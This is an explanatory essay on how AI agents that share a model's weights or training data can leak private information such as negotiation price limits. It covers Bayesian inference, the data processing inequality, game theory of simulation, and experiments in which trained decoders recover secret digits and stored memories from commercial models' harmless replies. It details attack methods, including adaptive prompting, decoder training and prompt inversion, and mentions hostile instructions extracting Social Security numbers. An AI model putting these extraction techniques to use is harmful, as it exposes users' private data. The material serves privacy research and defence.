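# Information leakage between AI agents that share weights or training data

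## What two agents share and what each keeps private

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task for someone. It reads that person's instructions and files, uses tools such as email or a calendar, and writes to other people or agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that almost all rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two agents that work for people with opposed interests may therefore run on the same model, which raises the question of whether either agent can use that model to work out what the other's user wants to keep secret.

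In a hypothetical sale of a used van, one AI agent bargains for the buyer and another for the seller. The buyer has told her agent that she will pay up to $9,000 and has given it access to her email, which includes a letter showing that she starts a new job on Monday and needs a van for it. The seller's agent knows that he would accept $7,500 and can open a folder with his overdue loan statements. Economists call such a limit a reservation price, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines as the highest a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. The two sides are bargaining over the $1,500 between their limits, of which the buyer keeps $1,000 if the van sells for $8,000. A seller who knew her limit could hold out for close to $9,000 and leave her almost nothing. Both agents run on the same commercial model, accessed over the internet.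 In this example, the buyer's agent is the counterpart, because its information is at stake, and the seller's agent is the observer, though the roles could be reversed.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees spent a week letting AI agents trade their belongings. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what to buy and sell and at what price, and the answers became private instructions for that person's agent. In the run whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, so buyers and sellers shared the same weights. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

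### One set of weights, two contexts

The two van agents share the same weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a model responds. Answering a request does not change them. Each agent has its own context, which is the text the model has before it when it answers. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's context as a growing transcript. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions and is usually hidden from outsiders. The user's request comes next, followed by everything the agent writes and its tools return.

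A price limit typically sits in the system prompt. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining agents, prints its template, which gives the agent its own limit with the assurance "This will not be exposed to the other agent." The software does not pass the limit along, but the other agent may still be able to deduce it. The buyer's letter about the job enters the context once her agent opens it. Assistants also keep notes about their users from one day to the next, and these memory files become part of the context too, as Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. The files do not change the model's weights.

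A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a context, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, put the size of that vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If x is the context and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply y is

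P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The weights fix the function P, which is the same for both agents. Each agent has its own x. The seller's agent sees y.

Identical weights don't let either agent see the other's context. The provider's computers process each request separately, and nothing from the buyer's context enters the weights that the seller's agent uses. If the seller asks his agent for the buyer's limit, it can only guess. But shared weights can help one side infer the other's input from its output, just as someone who sees 49 on another person's calculator and knows that the last key pressed was "square" can work out that the input was 7 or −7.

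The seller's agent can try something similar. It can give the shared model a guessed context ("your limit is $9,000"), see how the model bargains, and compare the result with what the buyer's agent wrote. This simulation relies on the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed messages if the guess were true. Inferring the context is harder with language than with the calculator, because sampling makes the same context produce different replies and many contexts can produce the same one. For example, a buyer with a limit of $8,500 and one with a limit of $9,500 could both plausibly write "Would you take $8,000?"

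### Secrets in the context and secrets in the weights

The secrets so far have all been in the counterpart's context, but training can also leave secrets in the weights. Suppose that years ago the seller described his debts on a public forum under his own name, and the model's developer included that forum in the training data. The model may have memorised the passage. If it did, every copy of the model contains it, including the buyer's agent. The buyer's agent could then try to extract the passage without communicating with the seller's agent.

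The two kinds of information are open to different attacks and need different defences. Her $9,000 limit is new, belongs to one conversation, and can reach the seller only through her agent's output. His forum post is old and is open to anyone who can query the model, including people with no part in the sale. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also treat extracting training data and stealing prompts and context as separate goals. But if a provider later trains a model on its customers' conversations, the contents of a context can end up in that model's weights.

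### What the observer can get hold of

How well an attack succeeds depends on what the observer receives. The table starts with the ordinary case and moves to rarer ones. The shared server doesn't quite fit this order because it concerns the systems around the model.

| Access | What reaches the observer | In the van sale |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The counterpart's messages | The normal case: offers and small talk in a chat |
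| Token probabilities | The probability of every possible next token, chosen or not | Only if the buyer's side exposes its model's raw output |
| Weights | The whole model, to run and inspect at will | Only if the developer has published the weights |
| Exchanged internal values | Numbers the counterpart's model computed while reading its own context | Only if the agents pass these to each other in place of text |
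| Shared server | Response times, packet sizes and similar traces | Possible if the same machines serve both agents |

Researchers call the first row black-box access, and they call it white-box access when an observer has the weights and internal values. The amount of text matters even when an observer has nothing else. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that someone trying to recover a user's prompt sees a single output, while someone trying to recover a system prompt can collect many, because the same instructions shape every reply. A negotiation falls between these cases, with perhaps a dozen messages that all depend on the same limit.

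A model's next-token probabilities contain information about its context that the sampled words do not show. Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities later in the text. The probabilities still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens that would hardly ever be sampled. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) concluded in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that such probabilities expose hidden prompts considerably more than earlier work had suggested. Even if a service returns only text, callers may be able to recover the probabilities if they can raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens. Morris and colleagues showed how to find each probability by binary search. The number of queries needed is the vocabulary size times the bits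 of precision, or about half a million for 32,000 tokens and 16 bits. No buyer's agent will answer the seller that many times, and the seller does not control the agent's settings.

An observer with a copy of the weights can calculate exactly how the model would respond to a guessed context, but the weights do not contain the actual context. In the van sale, the two agents share weights but neither has a copy, because the developer keeps the weights and both agents only send queries.

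Internal values are different because the other agent computes them while reading its own files. Some experimental systems let agents exchange these values to save time, often as a KV cache, the intermediate values a model stores for each token it has read. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, SipIt, that provably reconstructs the exact input from a model's hidden activations, so sharing such values can amount to sharing the text.

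### Same weights, same base, same data

In the strictest sense, two agents share a model when they run the same version with the same weights, as in the main run of Project Deal. Models from the same family can differ in their weights, as Opus does from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic assigned to some participants in two other runs. The agent index counts families, so its figures show that agents in many encounters probably share a model, but not how often they share a version.

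In a looser case, the two agents share a base model but differ in their fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower material. The seller might use a car dealer's agent that was fine-tuned on sales talk. His simulations would then run on a model closely related to the buyer's, and experiments would have to show how much less accurate they are as a result. Fairoze and colleagues found that decoders, classifiers trained to read a secret from a model's outputs, carry over partly from one model to another.

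In the loosest form of sharing, two companies train separate models on much the same public text. The models' weights differ throughout, so running a guessed context through one gives only a rough idea of how the other would behave. However, both may have memorised some of the same text, such as a particular forum post.

An observer also has to know which of these cases applies. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling outsiders that they are dealing with an AI, let alone which one. Nine of the agents let the customer choose among providers.

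### Terms for the attacks and for one defence

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a set, either a model's training data or the files in an agent's context. The fact that a record was included can itself be private. Vassilev and colleagues mention a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where anyone who learns that a neighbour took part also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

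Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs. The reconstruction tends to resemble the original data without matching it exactly.

Prompt inversion reconstructs the text in a model's context from its outputs or internal values. Morris and colleagues class it as a form of model inversion, but they aim to recover one user's prompt and try to filter out the training data. Suhail and colleagues accept any prompt that would make the model respond nearly as it did. That standard is too lenient for recovering a price limit, because limits of $9,000 and $9,200 may lead to the same messages even though only one is correct.

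A side channel is an unintended signal, such as response time or packet size, that depends on secret data. For example, if a shop assistant goes to the back room for five minutes before refusing an offer, the customer can infer from the delay that she probably asked the manager, whatever she says.

Differential privacy is a defence which guarantees that changing one protected item, such as one person's record, alters the probability of any output by at most a set factor, controlled by a number called epsilon. NIST says the usual method is to add random noise that obscures individuals but keeps the totals useful. In the classic survey version, each person asked about tax evasion secretly tosses a coin. They answer truthfully on heads, and on tails they toss again and let the result decide their answer. A single "yes" is then weak evidence that the person evades tax, but the researcher can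 still estimate how many people do.

### Disclosure and inference

An agent can leak a secret by stating it. Such disclosure is fairly easy to test for. Evertz and colleagues plant a secret string in an agent's environment and count a leak whenever that string appears in a message the attacker can see. In Project Deal, one participant's agent, looking for a bicycle, volunteered that it had "up to $100" to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65, so the disclosure did little visible harm.

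A secret can also leak by inference, when an observer deduces it though the agent never states it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured both disclosure and inference. The researchers gave assistants the stored memories of invented users, including three records that pointed to something sensitive such as diabetes, and had them answer routine requests that did not require revealing it. One assistant, booking a hotel, asked for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A reply counted as disclosure if it contained a word such as "diabetic". Inference was measured by how often a second language model guessed the attribute from only the request and the reply, minus how often it made the same guess about users without those records.

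When told to protect privacy, three of the five models tested disclosed the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reader could infer it in 16% to 25%. This measure favors the reader, because each assistant wrote five replies and the reader had three guesses at each. With a single guess, the range was 13% to 21%, still far above the disclosure rate.

That reader needed only general knowledge, not the assistant's own weights. A careful seller can do the same with the van. If the buyer's offers go from $7,000 to $8,000, then $8,500, then $8,700, the shrinking steps suggest that her limit is not far above the last offer. If her agent asks twice whether she could collect before Monday, she is in a hurry. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, instructs the buyer's agent to infer the other side's hidden position from price movements and wording, and never to reveal its own limit.

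Some clues, however, are useful only to a reader who knows the particular model. Fairoze and colleagues put secret numbers into the contexts of eight commercial models and asked for them outright 160 times. The models never revealed one, so a test for disclosure would have found no leak. Yet their answers to unrelated requests still varied with the secret. For instance, a model instructed to keep the figure 9,000 secret may produce that figure less often than usual. The seller would notice this only if he had already queried the same model many times, with limits he chose himself, and learnt what its answers normally look like. He would have to do that work only once, because he could then use the resulting decoder against other users of the same model.

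## What simulating a counterpart can reveal in theory

To learn the buyer's limit from her agent's messages, the seller has to reason backwards from those messages to what the agent's context might contain. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. It turns a prior, the probability the seller gave each possible context before reading the messages, into a posterior, the probability of each context given the messages.

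### From replies to a posterior

Let x be a guessed context, y₁ to yₙ the replies of the buyer's agent, and hᵢ the conversation before reply i, which the seller can see in full. Then

P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ P(x) · P(y₁ | x, h₁) · P(y₂ | x, h₂) · … · P(yₙ | x, hₙ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", P(x) is the prior, and the other factors are likelihoods, which the seller can get by simulation. If the provider returns only text, he has to estimate them by running the model many times and counting how often each output appears. He then calculates the right-hand side for every context he is considering and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

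Suppose a seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $8,500, $9,000 or $9,500. In its fourth message, the buyer's agent offers $8,600. The seller simulates that point in the conversation 100 times with each limit, and the simulated agent offers $8,600 once with a limit of $8,500, 20 times with $9,000 and 10 times with $9,500. The probabilities of the three limits are then 3%, 65% and 32%. Later the seller asks for $8,900, and the buyer's agent asks for a day to think. If simulated agents do that 10%, 30% and 15% of the time with the respective limits, the probabilities become 1%, 79% and 20%.

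The limit is only one line of the buyer's context, though. Her agent has also read the letter about the job, and a hurried buyer with a low limit might write much like a relaxed buyer with a high one. So the seller has to average the whole product over plausible versions of everything else he cannot see, and his estimate will be poor if he chooses those versions badly.

### How much each reply adds

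Evidence is easiest to add up in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. If x* is the true context and x a wrong guess, a reply y shifts the odds towards the truth by log₂ [P(y | x*) / P(y | x)] bits. That number is negative when a reply happens to fit the wrong guess better. Its average over the replies that the true context produces is

D(x* ‖ x) = Σ P(y | x*) · log₂ [P(y | x*) / P(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible replies. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two reply distributions. It is zero if both contexts make every reply equally probable and positive otherwise, so with enough replies the evidence comes to favor the true context.

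The number of replies needed depends on how strongly the secret affects them. Suppose an agent would answer "yes" to some question 60% of the time under the true limit and 50% of the time under the wrong one. Each answer adds 0.03 bits of evidence on average. A dozen answers, about as many as a negotiation supplies, would move even odds to roughly 1.3 to 1 in favor of the true limit, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 150. If the agent instead answered "yes" 90% of the time under the true limit, each answer would add 0.53 bits on average, and a dozen would give odds of about 80 to 1.

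Neighboring limits such as $9,000 and $9,200 are hard to tell apart for the same reason: the divergence between them is close to zero until the price approaches $9,000. An agent that raised its offers on a fixed schedule, whatever its limit, would give the seller no way to infer that limit until the schedule reached it.

### What running the model cannot add

Because the shared weights hold nothing from the buyer's context, whatever the seller computes with them depends on her limit only through the messages he feeds in. Information theory has a general result for this situation, the data processing inequality:

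I(X; G) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is the buyer's context, Y is the transcript, and G is the guess the seller computes from the transcript. I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Simulation cannot make the guess more informative about the limit than the transcript is.

A reader who knows the model can learn more from its replies than one who doesn't, even though both see the same text. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a model opens its messages with "Hi" when the limit in its context is an even number of hundreds of dollars and with "Hello" when it is odd. A seller who has run the model with limits of his own choosing, and so knows this pattern, can use the greeting to rule out half of the limits he was considering, while a seller who has never used the model learns nothing from it.

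If W stands for the weights, a seller who knows them can extract up to I(X; Y | W) bits, and a seller who knows nothing about them can extract up to I(X; Y) bits. Because her limit is independent of the weights, I(X; Y | W) is at least as large as I(X; Y), and the difference is the most that access to the model can add. The difference is zero when the agent simply states its limit, because anyone can read that. In the greeting example, the difference is the whole leak.

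Most observers fall somewhere in between, since they can simulate the counterpart with a different model. How much evidence they get from each reply depends on how well that model predicts the counterpart. If P* is the real reply distribution, and Q* and Q are the substitute model's distributions under the true and the guessed context, the average evidence per reply for the true context over the guess is D(P* ‖ Q) − D(P* ‖ Q*). The second term is the substitute's error when given the true context. If it exceeds the first, the average evidence is negative, and a seller using that model would tend to grow more confident in a wrong limit as he read more messages.

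The size of the replies also limits how much an observer can learn. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A random four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, so no observer can be sure of identifying it from fewer than 14 yes-or-no answers, however good the model. A price limit is easier to infer. There are 31 multiples of $100 from $7,000 to $10,000, or just under 5 bits, and people tend to choose round numbers. Ordinary messages have room for far more than 5 bits, but most of their variation comes from random sampling and the subject under discussion.

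Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, also measure leakage as the mutual information between an agent's output and its private data. They study chains in which each agent passes its output to the next, as when a buyer's agent passes its output to a second agent that words her emails. They prove an upper bound on the total leak in which each agent's leak is doubled once for every agent after it. For five agents that each leak 0.1 bits about their own secrets, the bound is 3.1 bits. This bound is loose. If the secrets are independent and the public inputs are fixed, the data processing inequality limits the total to the sum of the individual leaks, 0.5 bits.

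### A number the model avoids

The greeting habit was invented, but experiments have measured models avoiding a number they were told to protect. In an idealised version, a model's context contains a secret number from 00 to 99 and an instruction never to reveal it. An observer asks the model for random two-digit numbers. The model never gives the secret number and is equally likely to give any of the other 99.

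Every number that appears is then ruled out as the secret. A wrong candidate has a 98 in 99 chance of not appearing in any one draw, so after n draws the expected number of wrong candidates still unseen is

99 · (98/99)ⁿ

That comes to 88 after 12 draws, 36 after 100, about 0.6 after 500 and about 0.004 after 1,000. After 500 draws, the secret is the only missing number slightly more than half the time. The observer can identify the secret only by asking repeatedly, because each draw reveals little. The first reduces 100 candidates to 99, which provides 0.0145 of the 6.64 bits needed.

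This also works if the model only partly avoids its secret number, but the observer needs more draws. If the model produced the secret number half as often as each other number, each draw would add about 0.005 bits of evidence for it over any one alternative. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take around 2,000 draws.

Simulation helps because real models choose some numbers more often than others. Suppose a model normally picks 42 in 5% of draws and 90 in 0.1%. If 90 is missing from 500 draws, the observer has learnt almost nothing, because that would happen by chance about 61% of the time. The absence of 42 from the same draws would happen by chance less than once in 100 billion times. An observer who has run the same model with secrets of their own choosing knows its normal frequencies and can see that 42 is the likely secret, while one who assumed even frequencies would treat the two absences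 alike.

Fairoze and colleagues turn this into a general procedure for answering yes-or-no questions about a context. Before approaching the target, the observer writes some contexts for which the answer is yes and others for which it is no, collects the model's replies to chosen prompts, and estimates the probability of each reply in either case. The observer then sends the same prompts to the target, multiplies the estimated probabilities of its replies for each answer, and picks the answer with the larger product. This is Bayes' rule with the assumption that both answers are equally likely beforehand. For a condition that affects only one user in 50, say, the observer would also have to multiply each product by the prior probability of that answer.

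Long messages almost never repeat word for word, so instead of counting whole replies, the observer has to count some feature of them or train a classifier. One of the decoders Fairoze and colleagues tested uses only how often each digit appears in replies to each prompt. Their observer has to know which model the target runs on and how many digits the secret has, but not the exact wording of the system prompt. The system prompt must also identify the number to protect, because a model told only to be discreet has no particular number to avoid.

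In the van sale, an agent built only to bargain has no reason to send the seller 500 random numbers. A general assistant that answers routine requests from strangers is more exposed.

### Recovering a whole hidden text

So far the observer has known everything about the context except a number or a yes-or-no fact. If he knows nothing about it, every possible text is a candidate. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves that the replies still single out one of them in principle.

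Their setting is a model that answers many questions under a hidden system prompt s*. An observer with the same weights can try any other prompt s and compute its loss, the average of −log P(y | q, s) over questions q and observed replies y. A low loss means that s makes the replies probable, so minimising it amounts to maximising the product of likelihoods in Bayes' rule. With unlimited data, the loss splits into two parts:

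L(s) = H + D(s* ‖ s)

H is the entropy of the replies, which is how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the true prompt. It does not depend on s. D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the questions. It is never negative and is zero when s is the true prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower loss.

Hu and colleagues also rule out ties between the true prompt and any other by extending a theorem about models' hidden activations to their output probabilities. If training began from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution and took a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability 1 any two different prompts give different output probabilities.

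Their data show that the divergence can be noticeable even when the replies look unrelated to the prompt. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Averaged over four animals, the loss was 0.410 under the true prompt and 0.523 under an empty one. The gap of 0.113 only approximates the divergence because they had removed badly formatted replies.

The proof assumes unlimited replies, exact arithmetic, unfiltered output and a temperature of 1, which means that sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The assumption of unlimited replies matters most in a negotiation, because a wrong prompt can easily fit a dozen messages better than the true one by chance. The theorem also sets no minimum difference between prompts. Two that differ by a synonym might diverge by a billionth of a bit per reply, so telling them apart at odds of 1,000 to 1 would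 take about 10 billion replies.

Even with unlimited data, the observer would have to find the right text. The prompts that Hu and colleagues used were 30 to 33 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹³⁵ texts of 30 tokens, far too many to try. The observer also cannot count on approaching the answer in small steps, since changing one token can change the meaning of a sentence, and a nearly correct text may score badly. Hu and colleagues call this a "difficult discrete optimization problem", and their method, SALVE, finds only prompts with a similar meaning. A seller who can guess the general form of the buyer's instructions avoids most of this difficulty, because he only has to try different amounts in one sentence.

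### Games in which one player can pay to simulate another

Game theorists have studied when simulation is worthwhile and how players behave when they know that others may use it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, including the result of any random choice, and then choose the best response.

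In the paper's main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI from a company called Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and the company split. If it defects, the company keeps all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she keeps her money. If she can pay a programmer $7,000 to test the AI first, there is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In this equilibrium, the company makes its AI defect 7% of the time, and Alice tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing.

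The value of simulating is what she would earn on average if she saw the AI's choice before acting, minus the most she could earn on average without seeing it. If the AI defects 7% of the time, seeing its choice earns her an average of 0.93 × $25,000 = $23,250, because she walks away when it would defect. Trusting it without simulating earns an average of $23,250 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. The difference is $7,000, which equals the price of simulating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value and price must be equal whenever a player simulates only some of the time. She would always simulate if the value were higher than the price, and never if it were lower.

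The same calculation shows how much knowing the buyer's limit is worth to the seller. Suppose the seller would accept $7,500, thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $8,000, $8,500 or $9,000, and can name one final price. His best choice is $8,500, which has a two-in-three chance of selling and gives him an average gain of $667 over his minimum. If he knew her limit, he would ask for exactly that and gain $1,000 on average. Knowing it is therefore worth $333, enough to pay for a great many queries to a model, although the queries will reveal the limit only as far as her agent's messages allow.

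In the trust game, simulation benefits both sides, but Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case where it harms both. Two people consider starting a business in which one of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, he will steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

That result depends on the simulator predicting random choices, which an observer of a language model normally cannot do. The copy gives the probability of each word but not which word the other agent will sample. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this weaker kind of simulation. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random, simulation reveals only that each move has a one-in-three chance. A randomly generated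 password stays safe, so the partners can do business. But simulation no longer helps in the basic trust game, because the simulated side can make its AI just reliable enough to be worth trusting, which leaves the simulator too little profit to cover the cost of simulating.

The players in these models have no private information, and Kovařík and colleagues leave games with private information to future work. The van sale is such a game because the seller doesn't know the agent's limit. Simulating the agent shows the seller how it would bargain with each possible limit, but not which limit it has.

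*Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) models a sender, such as a company that knows the quality of its product, who wants a receiver to buy. The receiver has a private signal that affects how much she wants the product. Before choosing a message, the sender can ask a limited number of questions to an oracle that simulates the receiver and answers whether she would buy after a given message. The oracle uses her actual signal, so each answer helps the sender narrow down what that signal is. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of receiver.

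A copy of the weights could not serve as this oracle, because the copy lacks the signal. In the van sale, the seller's equivalent of a question to the oracle is a real offer. Offers are riskier for him than questions are for the sender, because the buyer's agent sees them and can adjust its answers, and it may accept an offer he made only as a test.

Later work lets both sides simulate. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), two agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The paper's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A single simulation changes nothing, because agents who have watched one know their own encounter is real and can defect safely. So the simulated agents watch simulations too, and each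 new simulation has a small chance of failing to start, such as 1%, which eventually ends the chain. An agent then cannot tell whether it is real. If it is simulated and defects, the agents watching may defect in response.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to repeating the same game forever. The folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply, so almost any outcome can be stable if it gives each player more than it could secure alone. Programs that simulate each other separately can also cooperate, but according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the best-known method supports fewer outcomes than the folk theorem allows. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that programs can read each other in full, so that a program might know only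 that its opponent comes from the same model family.

Mutual simulation is poorly suited to people who want to keep secrets. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that if a language model counts as a program, the program includes its initial prompt and sampling settings as well as its weights. A device that faithfully simulated both van agents would need their prompts, which contain the buyer's $9,000 and the seller's $7,500, so the buyer and seller would each have to trust it with the number they want to hide.

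## Experiments that recover a secret value from ordinary answers

If a model never writes its secret number, then in theory anyone who collects several hundred random numbers from it can identify the secret by its absence. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether commercial models leak secrets this way while answering harmless requests. Their observer sees only text, like the seller in the van sale.

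### The predicate inference game

The researchers describe the attack as a game in which an observer tries to answer a yes-or-no question, called a predicate, about a model's context, such as "Is the buyer's limit above $9,000?" A challenger draws a context at random and gives it to the model. The observer sends the model a fixed number of prompts, reads the replies, and answers the question. The observer can base each prompt on earlier replies but must choose it from a permitted list. If that list contains no requests for the secret, any success above chance must come from replies to harmless prompts.

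To win, the observer uses the two-phase procedure described in the previous section. In the estimation phase, before the game, the observer uses an ordinary account and invented secrets to train a decoder on the public model's replies. In the reading phase, the observer applies the decoder to the victim's replies.

This is simulation done in advance, and the decoder supplies the likelihoods that a text-only service does not provide. The victim sees none of the preparation, which only the company that runs the model could notice.

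### Secrets of one to eight digits

Fairoze and colleagues tested two models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite), OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano) and xAI (Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast). The system prompt contained a secret code of one, two, four or eight random digits, with instructions never to reveal the code or hint at it and otherwise to answer normally.

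The researchers wrote 18 prompt templates. Some ask for long lists of random numbers with as many digits as the secret, and others ask for a single random digit, a recipe, a trivia quiz or a short creative paragraph. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies per secret to each prompt. The decoders ranged from a simple count of digits to small language models fine-tuned to predict the secret one digit at a time. A tenth of the secrets were set aside for testing. As a check, the researchers also trained decoders on replies paired with the wrong secrets, which did almost no better than chance.

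The decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 94% and 100% of individual digits from GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4. With four digits, the best attack recovered the whole secret 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% for a blind guess. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance.

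The 82% depended on choosing prompts adaptively. The observer first asks for random four-digit numbers and guesses the secret's first digit from the reply. If the guess is 7, the next prompt asks for four-digit numbers that start with 7, and so on. By the last step only ten numbers fit the request, so one that the model avoids is much easier to spot than among 10,000. The best result on Opus without adaptive prompts was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive method did worse, reaching 23% compared with 44% for fixed prompts.

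For GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, the decoders did no better than chance on secrets of four digits or more. The results for the first digit alone are less clear. With eight-digit secrets, the decoders named it correctly 19% of the time for nano and more than 30% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast.

These figures are all best cases, because the researchers report only the combination of prompt, decoder and number of replies that worked best for each model and length. With 100 test secrets, picking the best of 50 or more useless decoders would alone produce an apparent accuracy of about 17% per digit. That could account for most of nano's 19%, but not for the results on Opus or Gemini.

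The best decoder correctly named the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets every time. It could not have done this if the model had only avoided the secret itself, because no observer would detect the omission of one number in 100 million. The secret must therefore change how often the model writes a whole range of numbers, including many that only begin like the secret.

Decoding two-digit secrets is easier than the results suggest. There are only 100 possible values, and every value in the test had also appeared in training, so the decoder could learn the typical output for each one separately. A real observer could do the same, since 100 values are few enough to cover in training. With four digits, the adaptive decoders had to identify secrets they had never seen in training, so the 82% result is more impressive than the two-digit result.

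### Ordinary prompts and stored memories

In the two-digit test, nearly all the leakage came from requests for lists, grids or tables of numbers. Open-ended and conversational prompts produced no measurable leakage on any of the eight models. The choice of prompt matters a great deal because few strangers ask an assistant for lists of random numbers.

Another test used 178 real user requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and gave six of the models a one-digit secret. The researchers then deleted every digit from the replies, so the decoders could not simply read the secret or notice which digit was missing. The decoders still identified the digit far more often than the 10% expected by chance. On Opus 4.6, a decoder that compared the meaning of whole replies was right 61% of the time, almost the same as before the digits were removed. On GPT-5.4, a decoder that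 used only the length of the replies was right 41% of the time. Accuracy reached 26% even on GPT-5.4 nano, one of the models for which decoding longer secrets had worked no better than chance.

Oddly, answers to real requests leaked one-digit secrets, while answers to open-ended templates leaked nothing about two-digit ones. This is possibly because a single digit is harder to avoid without leaving a trace. A model avoiding 3 may list four items instead of three, but 37 would seldom come up anyway. The one-digit test was also small, with 80 prompt-secret pairs, and all ten digits had appeared in training.

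Most private information is not numeric, so Fairoze and colleagues also tested facts about people. They used an invented user from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for what assistants share from stored memories. They placed 15 randomly selected memories in Opus 4.6's context and had it carry out routine tasks such as writing an email. A decoder then guessed whether a particular memory had been in the context.

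The decoder's score was its advantage, the share of present memories it reported as present minus the share of absent memories it reported as present. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect decoder scores 1. The decoder scored 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a second language model that only looked for explicit mentions of the memory. One email, for example, explained a worker's productivity to a review committee and mentioned four days of leave for court appearances. Both methods detected the memory about the leave, but only the decoder detected that the context also said the user had read two books on adoption, which the email did not mention.

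The decoder made many mistakes, though. It caught about 64% of the memories that were present, but also reported about 32% of those that were absent. When the researchers adjusted it to match the other method's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it caught 14% of the memories, against 8% for the other method. To train such a decoder, the observer must also have a particular memory in mind, so the attack can only confirm facts the observer already suspects. Every memory came from the same user's profile, so the test does not show whether the decoder would work on another user.

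The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of knowing the model. The weaker method looked only for explicit statements, but a careful reader without access to Opus might have noticed indirect hints, as the reader in the hotel-booking example did. Such hints may account for some of the gap between 0.058 and 0.319.

In all these tests, the observer sent only harmless requests. In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues found that hostile instructions could make personal assistants running on Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leak complete Social Security numbers that direct requests had failed to extract.

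### How guarding a number exposes it

Fairoze and colleagues explain most of the numeric leakage by suppression, a model's avoidance of a value it was told to protect. They measure it as

S = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the secret among all the numbers of that length it produces, and P(uniform) is how often it would do so if it chose evenly. S is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it as often as chance would predict.

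The eight models ranked in nearly the same order by suppression as by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of that agreement comes from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Suppression predicts fairly well whether a model leaks, but it doesn't help much in predicting which of two leaky models leaks more. For example, Opus suppressed its two-digit secrets slightly less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

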